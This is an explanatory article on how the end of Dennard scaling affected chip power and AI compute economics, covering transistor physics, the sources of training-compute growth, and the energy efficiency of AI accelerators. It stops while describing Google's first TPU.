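# How the end of Dennard scaling changed the economics of AI compute growth

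## What was Dennard scaling, and why did it end?

Dennard scaling is the rule that shrinking a transistor and its voltage together keeps power per unit of chip area constant. Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM published it in 1974, and chipmakers followed it, with some large departures, until the early 2000s. While it held, each generation of chips had more and faster transistors, and the smaller transistors used so much less energy that most of the extra speed required no extra electricity. Software ran faster on a new computer without anyone rewriting it. Since the mid-2000s that has no longer been true, and anyone who wants much more computing has to buy additional chips and power to get much of it.

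### Transistors and the units of AI computing

A transistor in a digital chip works as a switch. Current flows between two of its terminals, the source and the drain, when the voltage on a third terminal, the gate, is above the threshold voltage. Below the threshold the switch is off, though a small current can still leak through. Chips represent ones and zeros as high and low voltages. Switching one transistor can change the voltage on the gates of others, so networks of transistors can do arithmetic. A clock signal keeps them in step, and a 3-gigahertz processor goes through three billion clock cycles a second.

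AI models mostly multiply and add numbers with fractional parts. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a large body of data, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Training and inference both happen mainly on accelerators, chips specialized for AI arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Because accelerators differ so much, analysts often count capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a 2022 accelerator with a peak of about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

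### Why power per area stayed constant

Switching costs energy because the gate of a transistor, along with the wire leading to it, is a small capacitor: charge has to flow in before the voltage rises. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame break the cost down. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V turns CV²/2 into heat and stores another CV²/2, and discharging it turns the stored half into heat as well. One full cycle therefore costs CV². If the clock runs at frequency f, and the transistor switches in a fraction α of the cycles, its switching power is

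P = αCV²f

Voltage enters squared, so a given percentage cut in voltage saves more power than the same cut in anything else in the formula.

*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance*, 2011) described how to scale down the standard type of transistor in digital chips, at dimensions of around a thousandth of a millimeter. The method divides the voltages and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by the same factor k. It also multiplies the concentration of impurities added to the silicon by k. Because electric field is voltage over distance, the field inside the transistor does not change, and the smaller device behaves much like the larger one.

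The rest is algebra. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by k²/k, which is k. Current falls by k as well. The time a transistor needs to switch is proportional to CV/I, where I is the current. That time also falls by k, and the frequency can rise by k. Power per transistor changes by

(1/k) × (1/k)² × k = 1/k²

Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its old area, so k² times as many fit in the same space, and power per unit of area stays the same.

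A typical generation had a k of about 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors per unit of area. The table shows one such generation with and without the fall in voltage.

| Change over one generation (k = 1.4) | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, frequency rises | Voltage fixed, frequency held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | ×0.71 | ×0.71 | ×0.71 |
| Voltage | ×0.71 | ×1 | ×1 |
| Frequency | ×1.4 | ×1.4 | ×1 |
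| Power per transistor | ×0.51 | ×1 | ×0.71 |
| Transistors per unit of area | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Power per unit of area | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.4 |

With the voltage fixed, raising the frequency as before doubles the heat from each square millimeter of chip every generation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) reached the same figure in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, which reworked Dennard's three-decade-old scaling rules for a constant voltage. They found that power density rises by k² per generation, or a factor of four in two generations. Even at a constant frequency, the heat from each square millimeter rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation if the transistors all stay as busy as before.

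### The rule in practice

No chipmaker followed Dennard's recipe exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) traced the supply voltage of microprocessors over two decades. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, through four generations, chipmakers kept it at 5 volts so that new chips would work in existing systems. They could do this because they had switched to CMOS, a circuit style that draws current mainly when switching and that cut a processor's power roughly tenfold. After that, voltage fell in step with feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometer, until the 130-nanometer generation (generations are named for a nominal feature size). Over a longer record, Dennard and colleagues found that voltage fell with the square root of the transistor's length, so halving the length cut the voltage by only about 30%.

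Power density still rose 30-fold over the period. Horowitz and colleagues attribute this mainly to designers who wanted more speed than the smaller transistors gave them. These designers improved circuits and divided the work of each clock cycle into shorter steps, which doubled the frequency every generation, while Dennard scaling allowed only a 1.4-fold increase. Dennard scaling therefore slowed the heating of real processors but didn't prevent it, because the industry used the margin to raise clock speeds. By the time voltage stopped falling, chips had little room left to run hotter.

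### Why voltage stopped falling

Lowering the supply voltage alone makes a transistor slower, because the current it delivers depends on how far the supply voltage is above the threshold voltage. Keeping the same speed requires lowering the threshold voltage too. But the threshold voltage also keeps the transistor off. Lowering it in proportion to the supply voltage exponentially increases leakage, the current through a transistor that is supposed to be off (De, 2016).

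The exponential arises because electrons in silicon have a spread of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier in a transistor that is off. The number that cross depends on the barrier's height relative to the thermal voltage, which is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature divided by the electron's charge, or about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Shrinking the transistor does not change this voltage. Horowitz and colleagues call this the fundamental problem and point out that Dennard had noted it in 1974.

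In an ideal transistor at room temperature, leakage rises tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the threshold voltage (26 millivolts times the natural logarithm of 10), so a 120-millivolt cut raises it a hundredfold. One ordinary generation of scaling divides the threshold by 1.4. If the threshold starts at 300 millivolts, it drops by 86 millivolts and leakage rises by a factor of about 27, before any change in the transistor's dimensions. Real transistors on a hot chip need a larger cut for the same increase in leakage. Dennard and colleagues found that a tenfold increase at high temperature corresponds to about 100 millivolts, and an example in Horowitz and colleagues' paper works out at 80. On those figures, a 120-millivolt cut multiplies leakage by about 16 to 32 rather than 100, but the hot chip leaks far more to begin with.

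For most of the history of scaling, leakage was small enough that engineers could leave it out of the power budget. Dennard and colleagues found that by the 90-nanometer generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage had become a significant part of total power in the worst case. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages any further would have raised total power for the same performance. In a 2007 retrospective on the 1974 paper, Mark Bohr of Intel also described leakage as central to the end of Dennard scaling.

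From then on, designers had to optimize the threshold voltage. Horowitz and colleagues calculated the best value for an inverter, the simplest logic gate, in 90-nanometer technology. It was 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply and 321 millivolts with a 0.55-volt supply. The best threshold therefore rose as the supply voltage fell, whereas under the 1974 recipe both fall together, and the circuit became slower. At the optimum, leakage is roughly 30% of active power. Designers deliberately made fast chips leaky because a less leaky chip of the same speed would have needed a higher supply voltage and more energy overall.

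The insulating layer under the gate was nearing its minimum thickness at about the same time. In one design study, Dennard and colleagues used a layer 1.15 nanometers thick, or a few atoms, and electrons tunnel through a layer that thin. They wrote that thinning had come to an end unless a different insulating material succeeded.

Dennard scaling has no single end date, though the commercial consequences of its end came more suddenly. Horowitz and colleagues found that voltage stalled from 130 nanometers on, and as early as 180 nanometers in the fastest processors. Dennard and colleagues placed the turning point at 90 nanometers.

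### Canceled processors and flat clocks

In May 2004 Intel, then the world's largest chipmaker, canceled two processors due the following year. eWeek identified them as Tejas, the next Pentium 4 for desktops, and Jayhawk, a server chip on the same architecture. MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004) quoted John Markoff of The New York Times, who wrote that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall" and would put several processors on one chip. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to the difficulty of making high-frequency processors at 90 nanometers and to their power consumption. It also reported that Intel was bringing dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months.

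Intel's spokesman, Bill Kircos, denied in IT World Canada that engineering or manufacturing difficulties lay behind the cancellation, and said the company had found it could deliver dual-core products sooner. That may be true as far as it goes, but it is hard to reconcile with the "thermal wall", and harder still with the plateau in clock speeds that followed. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* reports that clock speeds had climbed from tens of kilohertz to 3 gigahertz. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (Giasemis, 2025) dates the plateau from 2004. Fast desktop processors still run at only about 4 to 6 gigahertz.

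A core is a complete processor, and a multicore chip has several. Two slower cores can do the work of one fast core using less power, because a slower core can run at a lower voltage. Dennard and colleagues found that energy per operation varied with voltage to the power 2.5, so lowering the voltage by 24% halves that energy. The second core makes up for the lost speed if programmers can divide the work between the two. They calculated that, between the 65- and 32-nanometer generations, modest voltage cuts would allow four times as many processors on a chip, each about 32% faster, with no increase in the chip's total power. This assumed that manufacturers could control the variation in threshold voltage between transistors.

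According to Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, the number of switching events per unit of energy used to grow by a factor of about 2.8 each generation, enough to run twice as many transistors 1.4 times as fast on the same power. More recently it has grown by a factor of only about two, enough for twice as many transistors at the same clock speed. Smaller capacitance accounts for a factor of 1.4, and the remaining factor of 1.4 implies that voltage was still falling by some 16% a generation. The fixed-voltage columns in the table therefore show a limiting case, somewhat worse than what chipmakers faced at first.

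### Dark silicon

If the number of transistors on a chip grows faster than their energy efficiency, a chip with a fixed power limit eventually cannot run them all at once. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon."

The best-known forecast is *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011). They used data on 152 processors to work out the best available trade-offs between speed, power and area, and projected these from 45 to 8 nanometers. For each of twelve parallel programs, they searched for the fastest possible chip whose cores stayed within 125 watts and 111 square millimeters, the budget of a four-core Intel processor. They concluded that 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometers and more than half at 8. Average speed would rise 7.9-fold by 2024 on the industry's official roadmap, and 3.7-fold by the 8-nanometer generation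 on more cautious assumptions. Doubling in each of the five generations would have given a 32-fold increase. *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, a 2013 version of the analysis, projected that as much as 50% of the chip would be dark within three generations.

Power limits explained only part of the dark area. The model also stopped adding cores when doubling their number would bring less than 10% more speed, and it counted the leftover area as dark. Even with practically unlimited power, eight of the twelve programs sped up by no more than a factor of ten, because too little of their work could run in parallel. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried ray tracing, a graphics task that splits into many independent pieces, the best chip at 8 nanometers had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark. Neural-network arithmetic is much more like ray tracing than like a typical desktop program,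 so the headline figure was a poor guide to AI chips.

The cautious forecast for transistors has held up well. The official roadmap projected that frequency would rise by a factor of 3.85 by 8 nanometers, which would take a 3.2-gigahertz processor past 12 gigahertz, a speed no chip on the market reaches. The cautious assumptions gave a factor of 1.34, or about 4.3 gigahertz, which is close to what manufacturers built. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had called the roadmap much too optimistic.

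"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" (2011) assumed a fixed power budget of 125 watts for a chip's cores, an assumption that has held up badly. Even then, the paper had to explain why Nvidia's Fermi, a GPU with 512 cores, had so many more than its model recommended. One reason it gave was that the power of real GPUs had been creeping up. GPU power has kept rising since, and an H100 has a limit of 700 watts, though the comparison is loose because that figure also covers memory. Buyers of accelerators turned out to be willing to pay for the electricity and cooling.

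Designers gave more of the chip's area to caches (small, fast on-chip memories) and other circuits that switch rarely. They also ran cores below their top speed, or ran a few faster while others sat idle, and added specialized circuits that do one job efficiently. Much of a modern chip is idle at any given moment, but this is a milder form of dark silicon than the forecast of chips with half their cores permanently switched off.

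Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought the multicore era might be over by 2014, after nine years. Hennessy (2020) dates it from 2005 to 2017. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also warned, more boldly, that within three to five years chipmakers might find new transistors not worth the cost of making, and that Moore's law could then end well before manufacturing reached its limits, but this did not happen.

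### Moore's law continued

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It does not describe how much power they use. People often confuse it with Dennard scaling because the two trends continued side by side for thirty years, and doubling the number of transistors seemed to make computers faster automatically.

Transistor counts kept growing exponentially after 2005, even though Dennard scaling had ended. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* shows the trend continuing through AMD's Epyc, a 2017 server processor with 19 billion transistors. Surf Wiki lists Nvidia's B100, from 2024, at 208 billion, an elevenfold increase in seven years, or a doubling about every two years. However, both products join several pieces of silicon in one package, so some of the growth comes from using more silicon rather than smaller transistors.

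Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips with more and more transistors would have melted. This is persuasive for the years up to about 2005, but too strong as a general claim, because transistor counts have kept doubling for about twenty years since Dennard scaling ended. Chipmakers kept chips from melting by holding clock speeds steady and leaving many transistors idle, and they accepted higher power consumption.

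The end of Dennard scaling changed the cost of using the transistors. Under the 1974 scaling rules, a generation that doubled the number of transistors and ran them all 1.4 times as fast gave 2.8 times the switching for the same power. At a fixed voltage, the same increase in switching takes twice the power, which the chip's owner has to buy and then remove as heat.

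## Where has the growth in AI compute come from since then?

Training compute has grown much faster since Dennard scaling ended than it did before. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of more than 100 milestone systems. It doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010 (a factor of 1.5 a year), and about every six months between 2010 and 2022 (roughly fourfold a year). The estimate for the earlier period is based on only 19 systems, but even the fastest rate in its range, a doubling every 17 months, is much slower than the later rate.

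The training compute of frontier language models has risen by a factor of five a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. Chips have improved much more slowly over the same years. Developers got most of the growth by buying more chips, paying more for each one and running them for longer.

### Counting the hardware

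The compute that goes into training a model is the product of four quantities:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure in FLOP/s, and utilization is the fraction of it that the chips reach in practice. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, applies the formula to AlexNet. This image-recognition network from 2012 drew many researchers to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Its creators used two GPUs for five to six days:

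2 × (1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.33 × 475,200 seconds ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI assumed the 33% utilization. Counting the operations in AlexNet's design directly gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is close to the hardware-based estimate, though OpenAI warned that the hardware method can easily be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a billion times as much as AlexNet.

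Epoch AI has used the formula to break down the growth since 2018. Its sample consists of frontier models, those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Epoch fitted an exponential trend to each quantity separately, then repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results depended on which models were in the sample.

| Quantity | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
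|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | ×1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 0.34 | 27% |
| Number of chips | ×1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 0.52 | 41% |
| Training time | ×1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 0.43 | 33% |

Each share is the natural logarithm of one growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms, because the rates (1.41, 1.69 and 1.53) multiply and their logarithms therefore add. The sum is 1.29, and the number of chips contributes 0.52 of it, or 41%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) If the number of chips had stayed constant while the other two quantities grew as they did, training compute would have grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year instead of 3.6.

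That 3.6 is lower than the factor of 4.17 a year that Epoch got by fitting a trend directly to training compute. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data, because it doesn't know all three quantities for every model. Among the models for which it does, their product grows by a factor of 4.27 a year. The table omits utilization because Epoch had estimates for only 22 models. These suggest that utilization improved by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would account for about 7% of the growth.

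The percentages depend on how the analysis is done. If it includes only the five largest models at any time, the share of growth from chip count rises to 48%. If it starts in 2017, speed per chip grows by a factor of 1.6 a year rather than 1.4. More chips are probably the largest source of growth either way, but the uncertainty intervals for chip count and training time overlap.

Longer training runs account for a large share of the growth, even though faster clusters could have made runs shorter. Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, could repeat the two-week training run of OpenAI's GPT-3 in under two hours, according to Epoch AI. Developers have instead used the extra speed to train much larger models. Growth from longer runs should end first, because Epoch AI expects that runs of more than about nine months won't be worthwhile.

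### Counting the money

The same total is also the product of a budget and a price:

Training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

A cluster that is twice as large, or that a developer uses for twice as long, costs about twice as much. Growth in two of the three quantities in the table therefore mostly reflects higher spending. Growth in speed per chip partly does too, because faster chips have become more expensive. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. Buyers get about 37 times as much performance per dollar. On the logarithmic scale, the higher price accounts for about a third of the chip's improvement.

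*Trends in AI* reports that training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. The natural logarithms of the two factors are 1.25 and 0.40, so higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better price-performance for the rest.

The figures match more closely than would be expected given that they cover different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023, while Epoch AI gives no starting year for the cost trend. Epoch AI calculated price-performance by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, using 24 types of chip. The 90% confidence interval for its annual growth factor is 1.36 to 1.66. Growth was also less steady than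 a single annual rate suggests. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the three years of data are a weak basis for a trend.

Individual models give a similar split, though. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and cost $2 million in 2023 dollars, counting only the share of the cluster's cost that falls within the training period. On the same basis, Grok 4 cost $500 million. Between the two models, compute rose 1,600-fold, while spending rose 250-fold and operations per dollar rose only 6.5-fold, so spending again accounts for three quarters of the growth. At Grok 4's prices, GPT-3's $2 million would have bought about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 in 2022. These estimates are rough. Even records marked "confident" in Epoch AI's *Data on AI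 Models* can be wrong by a factor of three, but an error of that size matters less when the increase is 1,600-fold.

Spending's share of compute growth is lower in older trends. Epoch AI has also estimated that the cost of training large models grew by 2.4 times a year. Training compute grew by 4.17 times a year, so spending accounts for about 60% of that growth. This share may be lower because the two trends cover slightly different models and years, or because spending has since accelerated. The second explanation has some support, since Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

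Suppose that developers had to hold the cost of a training run constant. At 1.49 times a year, a tenfold increase in training compute would take

ln 10 / ln 1.49 = 5.8 years

compared with 1.4 years at the actual rate of five times a year. The uncertainty in price-performance gives a range of about 4.5 to 7.5 years. Growth of 1.49 times a year is also almost exactly the rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for the decades before 2010. This may be a coincidence, but a world with frozen budgets would look a lot like AI research in those decades, when training compute roughly kept pace with Moore's law.

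### Counting the machines

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a separate dataset of computers rather than models. They searched company announcements, rankings and news for systems that were operating, or due to operate, between 2019 and early 2025. They included 501 systems, each of which sat on a single campus, contained AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer of its time. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first ran.

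| | Growth per year (90% confidence interval) | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | ×2.5 (2.4–2.7) | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Number of chips | ×1.6 (1.5–1.8) | 28,000 | 200,000 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per chip | ×1.6 (1.5–1.7) | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | ×1.9 (1.8–2.1) | $200 million | $7 billion |
| Power | ×2.0 (1.6–2.2) | 13 MW | 300 MW |

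The leading AI supercomputer in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Half of the growth in the leading systems' performance since then came from more chips and half from faster ones. Speed per chip rose faster than in Epoch's breakdown of training runs, probably because the leading systems use the newest chips. The cost of these systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, which accounts for 70% of the growth in performance. That share is between the two estimates for training runs.

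The compute used in training runs grows four- or fivefold a year, while system performance grows 2.5 times a year. The gap is smaller for company-owned systems measured at the fastest number format their chips support, because developers have moved to less precise, faster arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of these systems grew by a factor of 3.0 a year. Training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these increases multiply training compute by 4.2 a year, the same rate Epoch AI found for frontier models after 2018.

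The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues think their cost estimates are within a factor of three of the truth in 90% of cases. The dataset isn't fully independent of Epoch's work, since three of the paper's four authors list Epoch as an affiliation and the chip data come from Epoch. Comparing Summit with Colossus exaggerates the rise in cost, because public projects like Summit often get larger discounts on hardware.

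The largest systems have grown faster than the trend predicted. Pilz and colleagues projected from it that the largest system would have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026. In November 2026, the largest known data center, Colossus 2, had an estimated 1.5 million, about twice what the trend would give for that month. According to *AI scaling*, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months (about 3.3 times a year) since the first Colossus opened in August 2024.

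### Why developers bought so much

The end of Dennard scaling helps to explain why more computing takes more chips and more electricity. It doesn't explain why anyone wanted five times as much every year, and the dates don't fit well either. Voltage had largely stopped falling by about 2005. Training compute did not speed up until some time between 2010 and 2012, when researchers took up deep learning. (Sevilla and colleagues saw no sharp break, and their results barely change with the starting year.)

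Other buyers faced the same physical limits but increased their computing power much more slowly. The fastest machine in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that began in 1993, improved by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023, according to an earlier study that Pilz and colleagues cite. Some of the difference from AI supercomputers is technical, because the Top500 measures 64-bit arithmetic and AI chips have improved fastest at lower precision. A better comparison is among AI supercomputers, where the leading company systems improved by a factor of 2.7 a year and the leading government and university systems by 1.9. Both groups could buy many of the same chips, but the companies had bigger budgets. Companies' share of the total performance in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

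Companies spent the money because larger models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and by a fairly predictable amount. OpenAI made this point in 2018, when it found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year. It attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from larger scale. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which GPT-3 and the first commercial products attracted investment, which paid for larger systems and better models, which attracted more users and investment.

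Some people drew the opposite lesson from OpenAI's analysis. *On AI and Compute*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, relays Ryan Carey's argument that the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in the largest projects. He concluded that the growth came mostly from higher spending rather than better hardware, and that even companies the size of Google and Amazon would soon be unable to afford it. Carey was right about the spending, but the rest of his argument has held up less well. Epoch AI did find that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year (90% confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9). One possible reason, which Epoch is not confident in, is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could catch up quickly, whereas runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed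 large dedicated clusters. But the growth didn't stop, because companies' budgets grew much further than the skeptics expected.

The end of Dennard scaling was at most an indirect, contributing cause of the deep learning boom. Once single processors stopped getting much faster, programmers had more reason to try parallel chips, and neural networks turned out to run very well on GPUs. But GPUs were already parallel because they were built for graphics, and gamers would have kept paying for their development anyway.

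### If Dennard scaling had continued

In the 1980s and 1990s, the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew about tenfold every four years, or by a factor of 1.78 a year, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, which draws on the economist William Nordhaus's long record of computing costs. That is the obvious rate to compare with today's 1.49 to see how much more the same money would have bought at the earlier pace.

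In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that, when new types of chip and cloud computing are included, the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after the mid-2000s, in line with its long-run trend. The decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. Chipmakers could still offer cheaper arithmetic without Dennard scaling, as long as customers could use it in parallel.

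If the gap opened in 2015, the rate of the 1980s and 1990s would have increased compute per dollar 316-fold over the following ten years. The increase is 54-fold at 1.49 times a year, and 20-fold at 1.35 times a year, an estimate that Epoch AI has used for AI hardware. At the older rate, the same money would therefore have bought roughly 6 to 16 times as much compute by 2025 as at these slower rates. That is a big difference, but at fivefold growth a year, developers increase their compute by the same factor in one to two years.

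Even this may overstate the loss, because the 1980s and 1990s were unusually good decades. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, which is within Epoch's range of 36% to 66% for AI chips since 2023. The comparison is loose, since Nordhaus measured general-purpose computers and Epoch measured specialized chips.

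The end of Dennard scaling made growth in training compute more expensive, but developers would have had to pay for most of that growth anyway. If price-performance had kept improving by a factor of 1.78 a year, fivefold annual growth in training compute would still have required spending to rise by a factor of 2.8 a year, and that increase would have accounted for 64% of the growth. Hardware has never improved fast enough to deliver fivefold annual growth on a fixed budget.

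The loss is easier to see in electricity, which Epoch's price-performance figures leave out because they cover only the chips' purchase price. Under the 1974 rules, each generation does 2.8 times as much switching for the same power, so three generations, or about six years, would bring a 22-fold improvement. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year from 2019 to 2025, which is less than sixfold over six years, even with better chip designs. If the 1974 rules had applied over those six years, a machine with the performance of Colossus would have needed roughly 80 megawatts instead of 300.

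## How do specialized chips do more work per watt?

An ordinary processor can use thousands of times as much energy to fetch and handle an instruction as to do the arithmetic. AI accelerators do more arithmetic per instruction, reuse the numbers they fetch from memory, and store each number in fewer bits. Since the end of Dennard scaling, these changes have raised the efficiency of AI chips far more than better transistors have. Most of these changes have inherent limits, though, and designers are already close to some of those limits.

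### Where the energy goes

Once voltage stopped falling, further performance gains depended on specialized processors, as Horowitz argued in *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014). His estimates of the energy used by single operations became a standard reference. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, lists them in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the 45-nanometer generation in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023).

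| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Add two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.4 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Add two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 0.9 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from main memory | 640 |

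When a processor reads two 32-bit numbers from main memory and multiplies them, the multiplication uses 0.3% of the energy. Distance accounts for most of the gap between reading and multiplying, because a longer wire takes more charge. Reading from a large memory spread across the chip uses about 50 picojoules, and Dally attributes 45 of them to sending the address out and bringing the data back.

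A processor also uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and collect the numbers it applies to. Fast general-purpose processors also predict which way a program will branch and start work early, then discard the results if the prediction was wrong. Dally gives 250 picojoules for one instruction on an ARM A15, a mobile processor, and 0.032 picojoules for a 16-bit integer addition on the same generation of transistors, so the addition accounts for about 1/8,000 of the instruction's energy.

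The layout of the chips reflects this. According to Stanford's John Hennessy in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), control circuits take up 30% of an Intel Skylake core and 2% of Google's second TPU. Arithmetic circuits take up 21% of the Skylake core and 39% of the TPU.

### More arithmetic per instruction

GPUs have simpler control circuits than ordinary processors and don't execute instructions speculatively. Even so, Dally estimates that fetching and decoding a GPU instruction and collecting its data uses 30 picojoules, 20 times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication and addition. Nvidia reduced this overhead per calculation by adding instructions that each perform more calculations.

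| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead as share of total | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 | 30 | 83% | 4.5 |
| Multiply two 4×4 matrices and add the result to a third | 128 | 110 | 30 | 21% | 1.1 |

The arithmetic uses about the same energy per operation in every row. Total energy per operation still falls 14-fold, because the chip spends the 30 picojoules of overhead once for 128 operations instead of once for two. Nvidia introduced the matrix instruction in 2017 and calls the circuits that run it tensor cores. By 2026 overhead had fallen to about 11%, according to Dally (2026), a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*.

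This works for AI because most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices, which involves many identical operations that can run together. A word processor or web browser rarely has 128 such operations ready at once.

### Reusing numbers in a systolic array

Matrix multiplication also uses every input several times. Take a small example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

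The top left entry is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the one below it is 3×5 + 4×7 = 43. Both entries use the 5 and the 7. The whole calculation takes eight multiplications, so a processor that reads both inputs from memory each time does 16 reads, although the inputs contain only eight different numbers.

A systolic array needs only eight reads. It is a grid of simple cells that multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbors. Here four cells hold the second matrix, with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. The first matrix enters from the left. The top row receives 1 and then 3, and the bottom row receives 2 and then 4, starting one clock cycle later. Each cell multiplies the incoming number by the one it holds, adds any sum arriving from above, and sends the new sum down. It also passes the incoming number to the cell on its right.

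| Clock cycle | Cell holding 5 | Cell holding 6 | Cell holding 7 | Cell holding 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The four results leave through the bottom, and no intermediate sum ever goes back to memory.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications, so reuse cuts the number of reads from 2n³ to 2n², a factor of n. For n = 256, the reads drop from 33.6 million to 131,072. On Horowitz's figures for 32-bit numbers and a small on-chip memory, the energy used by reads would fall from 168 microjoules to 0.7, while the arithmetic would take 77 either way. Passing numbers between cells adds some energy, but the wires are short.

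### Google's first TPU

H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described systolic arrays in 1979, but ordinary processors were improving so fast that few buyers needed them. Google became interested after projecting in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centers would have to double to run the speech recognition networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip that Google designed, built and deployed in 15 months. The chip handled only inference, using 8-bit integers.

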